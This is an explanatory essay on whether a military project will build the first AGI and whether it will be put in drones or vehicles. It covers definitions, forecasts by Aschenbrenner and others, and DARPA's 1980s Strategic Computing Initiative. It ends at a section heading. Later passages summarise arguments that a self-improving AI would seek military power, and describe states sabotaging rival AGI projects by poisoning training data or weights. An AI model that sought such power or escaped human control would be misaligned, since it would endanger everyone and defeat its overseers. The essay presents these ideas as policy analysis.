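# Will military projects produce the first artificial general intelligence, and will it be housed in non-humanoid machines?

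## What does the claim say, and what would count as its coming true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would match or exceed people across most or all cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, planning, learning and using language. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of job, such as translating text or spotting a vehicle in a satellite image. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have said they intend to build AGI. Armed forces have been involved in AI for longer than these companies. The US Air Force paid for one of the first AI programs, the Logic Theorist, in 1956, according to *A Survey of Military AI Technologies* (Madhavan and Sahu, 2024). Militaries now use narrow AI in drones, air defence, logistics and intelligence analysis.

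One forecast about AGI makes two claims. The builder claim is that a military project will produce the first full AGI. The body claim is that its makers will put it into machines that do not look like people, such as drones, ground vehicles and vessels. The forecast has no single author and combines arguments that different people have made for different purposes.

Neither half of the claim implies the other. If a company put the first AGI into a delivery drone, the body claim would be true but the builder claim would be false. The builder claim alone would be true if an army built an AGI that sat on servers and drafted war plans. The joint claim requires both halves, so it can't be more probable than the less probable half. Write M for "a military project builds the first AGI" and N for "that AGI goes into non-humanoid machines". Then P(M and N) = P(M) × P(N given M). For example, if M had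 a 30% chance, and N had a 50% chance given M, the joint claim would have a 15% chance. The "given M" matters because the halves may be correlated. Armed forces already own fleets of drones and vehicles, so an army's AGI may be more likely than a company's to end up in one.

### What "full" AGI means

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, for systems that rival the human brain and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". His examples include organising a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. His definition describes the work such a system could do but doesn't specify who would build it.

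*AGI*, a briefing from the AI-testing research organisation METR, lists several later definitions. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Others use a financial threshold, such as $100 billion in profits. METR's own threshold is expert-level automation of nearly all non-physical work, including long and complicated projects.

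The choice among these definitions affects who could build AGI first. An army could hardly be first to reach a profit target, since armies sell almost nothing. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the website of the US Marine Corps University, equates AGI with superintelligence, an intellect far beyond people in every relevant domain, so a machine only as capable as a person would not count. On a loose enough definition, AGI already exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Bubeck and colleagues saw a form of general intelligence in GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, because it solved novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. If GPT-4 counts as AGI, a company built it, and the claim that a military project will be first is false.

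The question is still open because "full" requires all cognitive tasks, not just some of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this against the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Following a theory of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results, it divides that standard into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth ten points, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI.

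On this scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have appeared since, so the totals now matter less than the pattern of scores across domains. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. A system could in principle score 90% with that same zero, a condition Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. It might pass almost any written exam and still be unable to remember what it learned on the job last week. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain, since a system with a good average can still be inadequate in one of them.

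Test results can also mislead because developers sometimes train a model on questions very close to those in the test, and engineers can cover a weakness with a workaround, such as by feeding a model a huge transcript in place of a memory. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat success on a set of test questions as usually necessary but not sufficient for mastery of a task, and they recommend rephrasing the questions to check whether the model can still answer them.

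Their standard weights the ten abilities equally, which they concede is one choice among many. A score of 100% means mastery of all ten, which is more than a college degree guarantees, so many educated adults might fall short. A developer could reasonably announce AGI well before its system met this standard, and a rival could reasonably dispute the announcement. If the leading projects are close together, the choice of standard could decide which one counts as first.

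Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, and METR's definition covers only non-physical work, so under either definition an AGI needs no body. Some commentators do require one. For example, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a website that tracks progress toward AGI, includes the ability to act on the physical world through a body. That definition excludes every bodiless system, which settles part of the claim about bodies in advance. A definition that doesn't require a body tests the claim more fairly.

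### What makes a project military

Armed forces can have four degrees of involvement in an AI system. They can fund early research or buy a finished system. They can also direct development, which means deciding when the work starts and stops, and own the result, which means holding a copy they may use as they see fit. The builder claim comes true only if they both direct the development and own the result.

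This test adapts the one in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a forecasting study. It defines a project as government-led if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquires the final model and so decides how to deploy it. In a military project, the armed forces, a defence ministry or an intelligence agency holds both powers. Every military project is therefore government-led, but a government-led project can be civilian. The study covers only the United States, but the builder claim would also be true if the project were Chinese or Israeli.

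The definition requires officials to have formal authority to start and stop the project, but they need not choose the training data or supervise the daily work. A private contractor can do all the engineering and even keep a copy of the model. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but never acquired the model, the project would not be government-led. Nor would it be if a law merely obliged the company to hand over a copy afterwards. According to the study, the two arrangements together could qualify, but this stretches the meaning of "government-led", because the government might never have asked for the project.

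Four cases show where the line falls.

If a company trains a model and then sells a copy to a defence ministry, the builder claim fails, however large the contract, because the ministry had no say over whether the model was built.

Defence funding for the basic science decades earlier would not make a project military either, because under the study's definition a project runs from the start of the training run to the moment the system reaches the threshold. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored AI work through the 1960s and 1970s, so if such funding were enough, almost any AGI would count as military and the claim would have no predictive value.

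A project still counts as military if a ministry takes over a private laboratory midway, controls the rest of the development and keeps the result. The transfer could cover the whole laboratory, just the team and its resources, or only the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the model). The ministry did not decide to start the project, but it can stop or continue it while the outcome is still open. If it took over after the system had reached AGI, it would be seizing a finished product, and the case would resemble a sale.

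If a civilian energy department runs the project, it is government-led but not military, so the builder claim fails. The study assigns control to whichever body makes most of the decisions about starting, stopping and deployment. An energy department could therefore supply the computers and data for a project that remained military, as long as defence officials made most of those decisions. This classification is most awkward in the United States, where the Department of Energy owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. An AGI from Livermore might well serve military ends, but a civilian department would have built it.

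Even with the line drawn, outsiders may not know who was first, because governments keep much of their military technology secret. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the systems that people call military AI, says that describing some of them takes educated guesswork. A ministry could reach AGI in secret, and a company could announce its own a year later. The public would then consider the builder claim false until the ministry's documents came out.

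### What counts as a body

Embodiment means giving an AI system sensors and moving parts through which it acts in the physical world. The moving parts are essential to the claim because, without them, a rack of servers would count as a non-humanoid machine and any AGI at all would make the body claim come true. Sensors alone are not enough. For example, Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product of the software company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars and acoustic detectors but does not move anything in the physical world.

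The model can run outside the machine it controls. A drone that takes radio commands from a model in a data centre gives that model sensors and moving parts, and therefore a body. A stricter reader could object that "housed in" requires the computing to happen onboard, without a link to a data centre. The looser reading makes the claim easier to satisfy, because the machine has to carry much less computing hardware.

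A humanoid robot has roughly human proportions, with an upright trunk, two arms and usually two legs. A non-humanoid system is any other machine that carries AI, such as a drone, a ground vehicle, a vessel, a fixed arm or a four-legged robot. A wheeled robot with a humanlike trunk and arms is a borderline case, but it counts as humanoid because the definition depends on overall shape and doesn't require legs. A wheeled cart with one arm is non-humanoid. If an army put the first AGI into a wheeled humanoid, the claim about who builds it would be true, but the claim about its body would be false.

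Software is also easy to copy, so the first AGI might run both a humanoid robot and a drone in the same week. The claim about its body would then need a rule for which machine counts, and the simplest is to choose the one in which the AGI first does regular work.

The possible outcomes fit in a small table, with an invented example in each cell.

| Who builds the first AGI | No body | Non-humanoid | Humanoid |
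|---|---|---|---|
| Military project | A war-planning system on a ministry's servers | **The joint claim: a ministry's AGI in drones, vehicles or vessels** | A ministry's AGI in a human-shaped robot |
| Civilian builder (company, university or civilian department) | An assistant in a company's data centre | A company's AGI in delivery drones or factory arms | A company's AGI in a household robot |

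The joint claim is true in only one of the six cells, but its chance is not one in six because the cells are not equally likely. The "no body" column is easy to forget in a discussion of robots. Wood and colleagues class many military systems as decision support, which sifts intelligence or ranks courses of action for a commander, and they treat weapons and swarms separately. An army might want a general intelligence for this kind of work at headquarters, where it would not need a body.

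### Who has said what

Most support for something like the builder claim comes from people who forecast a government project. The forecasting study cites two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted in 2025 that by 2027 the US government would be in close partnership with the country's leading developer and would control key decisions about training and deployment. As the study reports them, neither forecast puts the armed forces in charge, which the builder claim requires.

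The claim about non-humanoid machines has less explicit backing. Gubrud expected AI systems to be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and to develop through varied and unexpected forms, though he seems to have meant the design of minds as much as the shape of machines. He also expected the military to sponsor much of the research on molecular nanotechnology, his paper's main subject, but he did not extend that prediction to AGI. Writers on present-day military AI discuss drones and vehicles at length, but as carriers of narrow AI. Madhavan and Sahu add that AGI is not the dominant focus of military work.

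In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 specialists at a 2009 conference on AGI in Washington, with separate questions about AGI's body and its creator. According to AI Impacts' summary, *AGI-09 Survey*, one question was about whether the first AGIs would have physical, virtual or minimal bodies. A few respondents were confident that robotics was the right path, and the rest thought it probably unnecessary. In another question, the researchers asked how likely each of three possible creators (an open-source project, the US military and a private company) was to bring about a bad outcome for humanity, but not which was most likely to create AGI first.

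## Why would armed forces be expected to build it first?

The case for armed forces starts from an analogy with the atomic bomb. The US government realised that new physics could yield a decisive weapon, poured money into a secret project, and had a working bomb about three and a half years later. For AGI to follow the same course, five things would have to be true:

1. Governments come to see AGI as decisive for their security.
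2. They act on that view before companies finish.
3. They can supply more money, computing power and secrecy than companies can.
4. The work lacks money and organisation, not a scientific discovery.
5. State control doesn't slow the work down.

Different writers have argued for different items on this list, and some who accept the first reject the conclusion. The argument works only if all five are true. Even if each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

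### Will governments see AGI as decisive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment firm focused on AGI, makes the fullest case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to follow soon after AGI and to make the entire US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. He thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war, so he finds it absurd to expect the US government to leave the work to a start-up.

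In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a crash programme but agree about the stakes. They list capabilities the leading state might gain: a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once, better sensors that could reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, and a missile shield that could remove an enemy's ability to strike back. The cyberweapon would give its owner an advantage without disturbing nuclear deterrence, while the sensors and the shield could end it.

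The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects US security, and all 12 members voted to approve the report. However, the Commission only advises, and it offered no specific funding plan, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*. According to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the Commission's most ambitious proposal in 2025 was instead a "Quantum First" goal for 2030, and it put its advice on the technology race with China, including AI, in a classified annex.

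In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, Ben Zweibelson goes further than the Commission about the danger. He thinks a nuclear power might consider a first strike against a rival about to reach AGI, because afterwards it would be too late. He wants the "Free World" to win the race, but he asks the military profession to advise policymakers, companies and universities on why AGI differs from earlier weapons, not to build it.

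The main evidence against a general race comes from China. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. China's national programmes aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare, research and public services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Chan's account is hard to reconcile with that of Jacob Helberg, a member of the Commission, who warned of China's rapid advances in AGI, according to Digital Watch.

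A defender of the forecast could reply that one determined government is enough. China's armed forces certainly want better AI. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the Commission's 2026 report describes them as actively seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips. But they could want those chips for narrow systems, such as ones that guide drones or sort intelligence, and if Beijing isn't racing for AGI, Washington loses much of its reason to race. Some American strategists firmly believe that AGI would be decisive, but Chinese policy shows much less sign of that belief.

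### Will they act before companies finish?

Aschenbrenner's prediction of a US government project by 2027 or 2028 depends on a sequence of events. With each new generation of models, more officials come to believe that AGI is close. Then something frightens them, such as a model that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside American AI companies. Opinion in Washington shifts around 2026 or 2027. The leading companies merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

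His model for this is the start of the Covid pandemic, when Congress went within weeks from near-indifference to spending more than 10% of GDP. He also describes the slow start of the atomic bomb project, which supports the opposite conclusion. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, Roosevelt's government formed a committee that took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. Losing those two years did not risk letting a company build the bomb first, because none was trying. Several companies are trying to build AGI, so a similar delay could let one of them finish before the government.

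Aschenbrenner accepts that the government will be late. He leaves open whether it will step in a couple of years before the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, or in the middle of it. If it steps in mid-explosion, a company will probably have built the first AGI already, and the claim that a military project will build it first would be false. Zweibelson's article opens with such a scenario, in which OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026 and the US government seizes it the following year.

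In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on crash programmes, John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas argue that governments could move faster than their usual habits suggest. They suppose that officials keep asking whether any amount of money would get them to AGI quickly. While the answer is no, governments lose little by cooperating with other countries. Once the answer becomes yes, each government also has to assume that its rivals have reached the same conclusion. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both might prefer that neither raced. A government might therefore start at once, even if it doubted that the science was ready.

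This makes it more plausible that a government project would start suddenly, but not necessarily early. Officials would probably learn that AGI was within reach by watching companies approach it. Governments are therefore more likely to want AGI than to act in time to build it first.

Even if they did move in time, the project might still not be military. Aschenbrenner describes something closer to a military project than the phrase "government project" suggests. He calls it "integrally a defense project" and compares its likely form to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Such a contract would qualify as military, because the Pentagon can cancel an order and keeps what it buys. He also mentions a joint venture between the government, AI companies and cloud providers, which might not qualify, because the companies could keep the power to start and stop the work. The Commission's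 plan is similarly unclear. It would give contracting powers to the executive branch as a whole, and it mentions the secretary of defense only as the official who would give the project priority for supplies.

### Can they supply more than companies can?

In 2020 the financial case for expecting a state to build AGI first looked strong. Levin and Maas calculated that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year then. Civilian science projects had received far less. The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year in today's money, and the ITER fusion reactor just under $2 billion. They thought only a few of the richest states could pay for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

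Companies have since overtaken that figure. According to Chan, Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and four American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* puts 0.4% of US GDP today at about $100 billion, roughly the yearly commitment to Stargate, a private data-centre venture. The four companies therefore planned to spend about six and a half times what a government would spend if it repeated the Manhattan Project at its peak share of the economy.

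A government could spend more on AI, but its greater advantage is legal authority. The Commission recommended a "DX rating" for AI equipment, the highest priority in the US system for defence supplies, which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. A government with such powers could combine chips that several companies now use separately, giving one project more computing power than any single company has. It could also take over the leading company partway through its work, and then it wouldn't need to match private spending because it would inherit what the company had already bought. This is the best version of the argument, but the military project would then be a continuation of a private one.

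China's government would have less to take over from its companies. Chan reports that US export controls and a shortage of capital hold back Chinese developers, and that Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. Chinese factories also struggle to make advanced chips in volume because the controls deny them the best chipmaking machines. Beijing can direct its companies more freely than Washington can, but they would still be short of advanced chips.

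The state's clearest advantage is secrecy. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence to steal a model's weights. Intelligence agencies can vet staff, watch for spies and guard buildings in ways that companies cannot. Good security prevents a rival from copying the work, but it doesn't bring AGI any closer and may delay it.

### Is money what the work lacks?

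Extra money speeds up work on some problems much more than others. Levin and Maas use the atomic bomb as an example. If the US government had spent 40% of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew what to spend the money on. By 1942, physicists had divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on at the same time, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosive charges.

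Levin and Maas call this property of a problem its "surface area". A problem with a larger surface area can usefully absorb more people and money at once. They say a technology has reached the "runway" when scientists have made the main theoretical breakthroughs and a very large engineering effort could finish the job within several years. They propose six signs that AGI has reached that point. The table lists them alongside a rough assessment of the situation in 2026.

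| Sign | What would favour a crash programme | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined sub-problems | Solving a known list of problems would add up to AGI | Partial: researchers can list missing abilities, but not how to supply them all |
| Production function | Developers can predict how performance rises with computing power, data and training time | Partial: past trends help, but useful training data may run short |
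| Capital intensity | Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights | Strong: the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Parallel approaches | There are several ways round each obstacle | Mixed: many laboratories, but mostly variations on one design |
| Feedback speed | Researchers can test ideas quickly | Mixed: fast for coding, slow for skills that take months to learn on the job |
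| Behaviour of insiders | Laboratories and governments spend as if they had a plan | Strong for companies, weak for governments |

In 2020 Levin and Maas concluded that the field had probably not reached the runway. Much of their evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although several technology companies could have afforded it. They reasoned that these companies would have been investing far more if anyone had a convincing plan for AGI.

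By the same reasoning, present spending suggests that the field is on the runway, or at least that well-informed people believe so. But a company might build data centres to sell ordinary AI services, without expecting AGI. Insiders can also misjudge the science, as Levin and Maas think DARPA did in the 1980s. The first sign matters more, and it is less favourable. The bomb's designers knew what each part of the project had to achieve. The ten-ability scale in *A Definition of AGI* shows where models fall short, but not how to build what is missing. Lasting memory, for example, might need only more engineering, or it might need an idea that nobody has had yet. The test is therefore partly met, and is much closer to being fully met than it was in 2020.

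Even strong evidence that more funding would produce AGI would pose a problem for the military forecast, because the best such evidence is that companies are spending so much on it, and the more they spend, the less a government can add. Levin and Maas described a crash programme as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. In 2020, when the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million, a rich state could easily have funded a programme of that size. Ten times Stargate's yearly commitment would be about $1 trillion, or 4% of US GDP. According to The New Atlantis, another tenfold rise in AI funding is probably possible, but from a mixture of commercial and security motives, so much of it could go to companies.

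Levin and Maas also consider the possibility that there is no runway, because AGI depends on one last discovery that is cheap to put into practice and suddenly makes existing hardware far more capable. A crash programme would then have nothing to speed up. Whoever made the discovery would have the advantage, and that could as easily be a university group as a defence laboratory. They think this less likely, since large engineering efforts completed the most comparable past projects.

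### Would state control slow the work?

Aschenbrenner says he would almost never recommend heavy state involvement in technology, and he isn't confident that a government AGI project would be competent. The security he wants would also burden researchers, who would face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms designed for classified material, and have less freedom to leave. Some would fail the vetting, and others would refuse to join.

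Aschenbrenner would leave most of the engineering with companies. Boeing built the B-29 bomber for the US military during the Second World War, at a greater cost than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it had learned from military bombers in its first jet airliner. This shows that a company can do ambitious work under military direction, but not that such direction would speed up a company already moving fast with its own money. Aschenbrenner himself says that almost no one has worked out how to organise such a project.

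A government might also slow the work deliberately. Aschenbrenner argues for merging the companies partly because competition makes it harder for them to be cautious. A single project could "spend some of our lead" on safety, for instance by postponing a training run for three months while researchers investigated a worrying result.

Such delays could keep the project from being first. If it had absorbed every leading American company, it would have no serious rival at home and would only need to stay ahead of China. Chan says that the best Chinese models trail the American frontier by several months or more. A reorganisation that took a year could use up that lead, and a Chinese company, rather than the Chinese army, might then get there first. If the project had absorbed only one American company, a much shorter delay would be enough for it to lose.

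Rivalry, however, could make officials reckless. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a government afraid of falling behind might accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of its AI. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. A project willing to take much larger risks could skip tests that a more careful company would run, although companies in a race face a similar temptation.

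In the book chapter *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger argue that an AI able to improve itself would have a reason to seek military power whatever its original purpose, since it might need to fight rival AIs or bargain with them. The strength of this motive would depend on how quickly the AI improved and how many rivals it had. They expect the motive to merge with national defence, and they think that a superintelligence created in a defence setting would improve faster but have distorted values. The extra speed would come once the system had begun to improve itself, so it gives little reason to expect a military project to get that far first. And if a company's AI turned to military ends after its creation, the company would still have built it.

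### Would rivals let the project finish?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one of them a monopoly on superintelligence. The bomb analogy misses this danger because Germany and Japan did not know enough about the Manhattan Project to stop it, whereas a modern rival probably would know about an AGI project. The rival would have reason to attack whether or not it expected the project to succeed. A successful project could let its owner dominate every other state, and an owner that lost control of the system would put every other state in danger as well. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

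The sabotage could begin covertly, with spies learning how the project worked. Hackers or bribed insiders could then tamper with its training data or weights so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, an open cyberattack could disable the cooling system or a nearby power plant. A missile strike on the data centre would be a later step, though Hendrycks and colleagues think it would probably be unnecessary. Putting the data centre deep underground would protect it from missiles but not from insiders or hackers, and construction would take three to five times as long and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

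They apply this to the Commission's proposal, picturing a compound in the American desert, full of requisitioned chips and easy to see by satellite, with the declared aim of overtaking China for good. They argue that China would not wait for the project to succeed, so the most likely result would be a dangerous escalation.

The threat of attack is a serious objection to announcing such a project, but it does not clearly make a company more likely to come first. A private data centre is just as visible and less well defended, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the largest corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects". A rival that feared superintelligence itself would have the same reason to attack a company's project. The threat gives companies an advantage only if rivals find them less alarming than armies, which is plausible while they are selling office software but less so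 as they approach AGI. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, counts the threat among the reasons why the government must take charge and guard the data centres.

States have also held back from preventive attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Could a government build AGI in secret?

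A military project would avoid provoking rivals if a government could keep it secret. Levin and Maas point out that it wouldn't need a remote compound like Los Alamos. A state could covertly support private companies and spread the computing over many sites. In 2020 they doubted that any state had done so, because AI researchers worked openly enough that a secret programme would have started persistent rumours. Companies have since become more guarded about their research, so an absence of rumours is now weaker evidence that no such programme exists.

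The project would first need chips, probably hundreds of thousands. A US agency that ordered so many from Nvidia would leave other customers waiting, and suppliers and investors would probably notice. China's government could buy from domestic makers instead. Chan reports that Huawei expects to produce 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026 and that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so a project would need more of them, and taking a large share would leave Chinese companies visibly short of chips. It is easier to hide who is using chips than to hide the chips themselves. According to UA.News, the Commission found that Chinese companies had gained remote access to Nvidia chips in third countries, including Malaysia.

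Electricity use would be harder to conceal. The largest American data centres are approaching a gigawatt, about the output of a big nuclear reactor, and need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Spreading the work over smaller sites would make each one less conspicuous, but would make it harder for the chips to work together on one model. Even so, it is hard to tell from a satellite photograph whether a data centre serves a chatbot to the public or trains a model for an intelligence agency.

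Aschenbrenner puts the core team at a few hundred people, small enough to house in one place. But many of the best researchers are well known, and colleagues would notice if dozens of them stopped publishing and left their jobs in the same year. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a large fraction of the top researchers an American project needed would be Chinese nationals. The project would have to clear them for secret work or manage without them.

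The budget might also reveal the project. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress and the vice president, but Aschenbrenner expects an AGI project to cost trillions and thinks Congress would have to be involved. Levin and Maas suggest that outsiders watch for unexplained public spending on new partnerships with companies, and for sudden nationalist changes in AI policy.

All of this makes a separate secret project look very difficult, but secretly controlling a company's project would be much easier because the company would already have an innocent explanation for its chips, electricity and staff. The government would need to hide only an agreement giving defence officials the power to stop the work and the right to the finished model. The builder claim could then come true even though a private company appeared to outsiders to have built the first artificial general intelligence.

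## What happened when defence agencies tried to build intelligent machines?

The US Department of Defense has funded attempts to build intelligent machines for decades, mostly in the open. The largest was the Strategic Computing Initiative, which its research agency DARPA ran from 1983 to 1993. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put its cost at about $1 billion on top of DARPA's normal spending on computing. That was about 0.002% of US GDP a year, with GDP averaging roughly $5 trillion over the period. The Manhattan Project's share at its peak was about 200 times larger.

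Their history calls for a little caution. DARPA commissioned it, argued with the historians over who would control the conclusions, and withdrew funding before they had finished. The historians never got all the files they asked for, although they didn't suspect a cover-up. The $1 billion figure comes from two undated lists that don't show whether DARPA had spent the money or only committed it.

### A pyramid with machine intelligence at the top

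Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drew his plan as a pyramid. Shared tools, such as a service for making experimental chips, formed the base. Above them came better chips, then computers that used many processors at once, then AI software, and finally machine intelligence. Kahn wanted to advance all the layers together, so that the chips would be ready for the computers and the computers for the software. His official goal, "a broad base of machine intelligence technology", was vaguer than AGI. But Roland and Shiman describe an ambition close to AGI, to build machines that would carry out ten billion instructions a second and could see, hear, talk and reason like people.

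Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, doubted Congress would pay for this unless the armed forces got something they could use. He insisted on three applications, each with a timetable: a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. Cooper expected work on these products to drive the research. Kahn thought nobody could predict which products the research would make possible.

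The plan DARPA published in October 1983 included both ideas without settling the disagreement. In practice, work on the vehicle started before much of the research it was supposed to use. Its builder had a contract by August 1984, but some of the researchers developing its vision software waited another year for theirs, and three groups waited until 1986.

### What the armed forces got

DARPA planned a scout vehicle for the Army that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 km/h, plan its own route, avoid obstacles and report what it found. The planners estimated that its vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when computers of the time ran 30 to 40 million. The vehicle would also need an expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, such as "if the object ahead is a tree, treat it as an obstacle". The planners wanted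 about 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems held about 2,000 and applied 50 to 100 a second.

The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle, an eight-wheeled box about three metres high, and tested it near Denver. In May 1985 it followed a road for one kilometre at a slow walking pace. DARPA claimed this was a hundred times faster than any earlier driverless vehicle.

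Progress after that was uneven, mainly because the vehicle often failed to locate the road. Shadows, dirt on the tarmac and the glitter of polished pebbles in low autumn sun all caused errors. One road-following program assumed that the ground was flat. Its replacement coped with hills but failed on curves, and a later version that handled curves ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

By the summer of 1987 the vehicle could choose a route across open country from a digital map and steer around gullies and bushes. That November it reached 20 km/h on a road. DARPA cancelled the programme the following April, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. The Army had never asked for the vehicle and showed little interest in it, and one officer complained that it would be an easy target because it was big, slow and white.

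DARPA's schedule of public demonstrations was partly to blame. Martin Marietta could not risk failing in front of Congress and the press, so its engineers chose proven parts over experimental ones and tuned the vehicle for the next test. Cooper's theory was that an application would pull new research into use, but Roland and Shiman conclude that this application stifled the research.

The Air Force's Pilot's Associate project was meant to combine five expert systems that would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. The project produced some useful components but ended before anyone had a complete assistant.

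The Navy did best, ending up with two expert systems that were useful for planning and analysis. Developers set up a test system near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data that the headquarters received. Officers tried each version under working conditions and told the developers what to fix. The Navy had a specific job in mind, and it helped to design and pay for the tool. That is a good way to get working software, but it also steers developers towards narrow AI, because a machine can track a fleet's readiness without being able to do everything else a person can.

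### What happened to the general part

The initiative's four areas of AI research fared very differently.

| Area | Ambition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, in moderate noise | Researchers met the target |
| Language understanding | Let people question and command computers in ordinary English | Researchers exceeded the plan's milestones |
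| Vision | Carry out reconnaissance in a changing environment by 1993 | DARPA scaled back the goal in 1987, and researchers never found a general method |
| Expert systems | Produce one general-purpose system that would serve every application | The general system never worked, so developers built a separate one for each job |

The last row mattered most for machine intelligence. DARPA had hired two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to write an expert system that anyone could fill with knowledge of any subject. The system had to combine several techniques, such as chaining rules together and reasoning with uncertain facts, but the companies could not get them all to work in one program. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, soon lost faith in the effort. The specialised systems kept improving, but nobody could combine them into a general one.

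Poor management made this worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on Strategic Computing, none of which lasted. By the end of 1985 Kahn, Cooper and most of the other founders had left. Budget cuts followed. President Reagan protected the Strategic Defense Initiative, his missile-defence programme, so the cuts fell more heavily on programmes like Strategic Computing. In a defence ministry, long-term AI research can lose funding to weapons programmes with more powerful backers.

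DARPA eventually dropped machine intelligence as a goal and moved the effort to high-performance computing. Much of what survived was hardware. The initiative helped prove that computers with thousands of processors could do practical work, although Thinking Machines, the best-known company it supported, stopped making them. DARPA also paid for MOSIS, a service that made chips from designs by students and researchers. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, reports that MOSIS cost users a few hundred dollars a chip and handled 1,880 projects in 1989, its busiest year.

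The most celebrated software was DART, a logistics program that helped the US military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything the initiative had spent on AI. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, went further, saying it had repaid 30 years of the agency's AI investment within months. Reis had an obvious interest in saying so, and *ARPA and SCI* remarks that the comparison might also show how inefficient military logistics had been, or how little DARPA had invested. Even if his figure is right, DART only scheduled transport.

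### The civilian comparison

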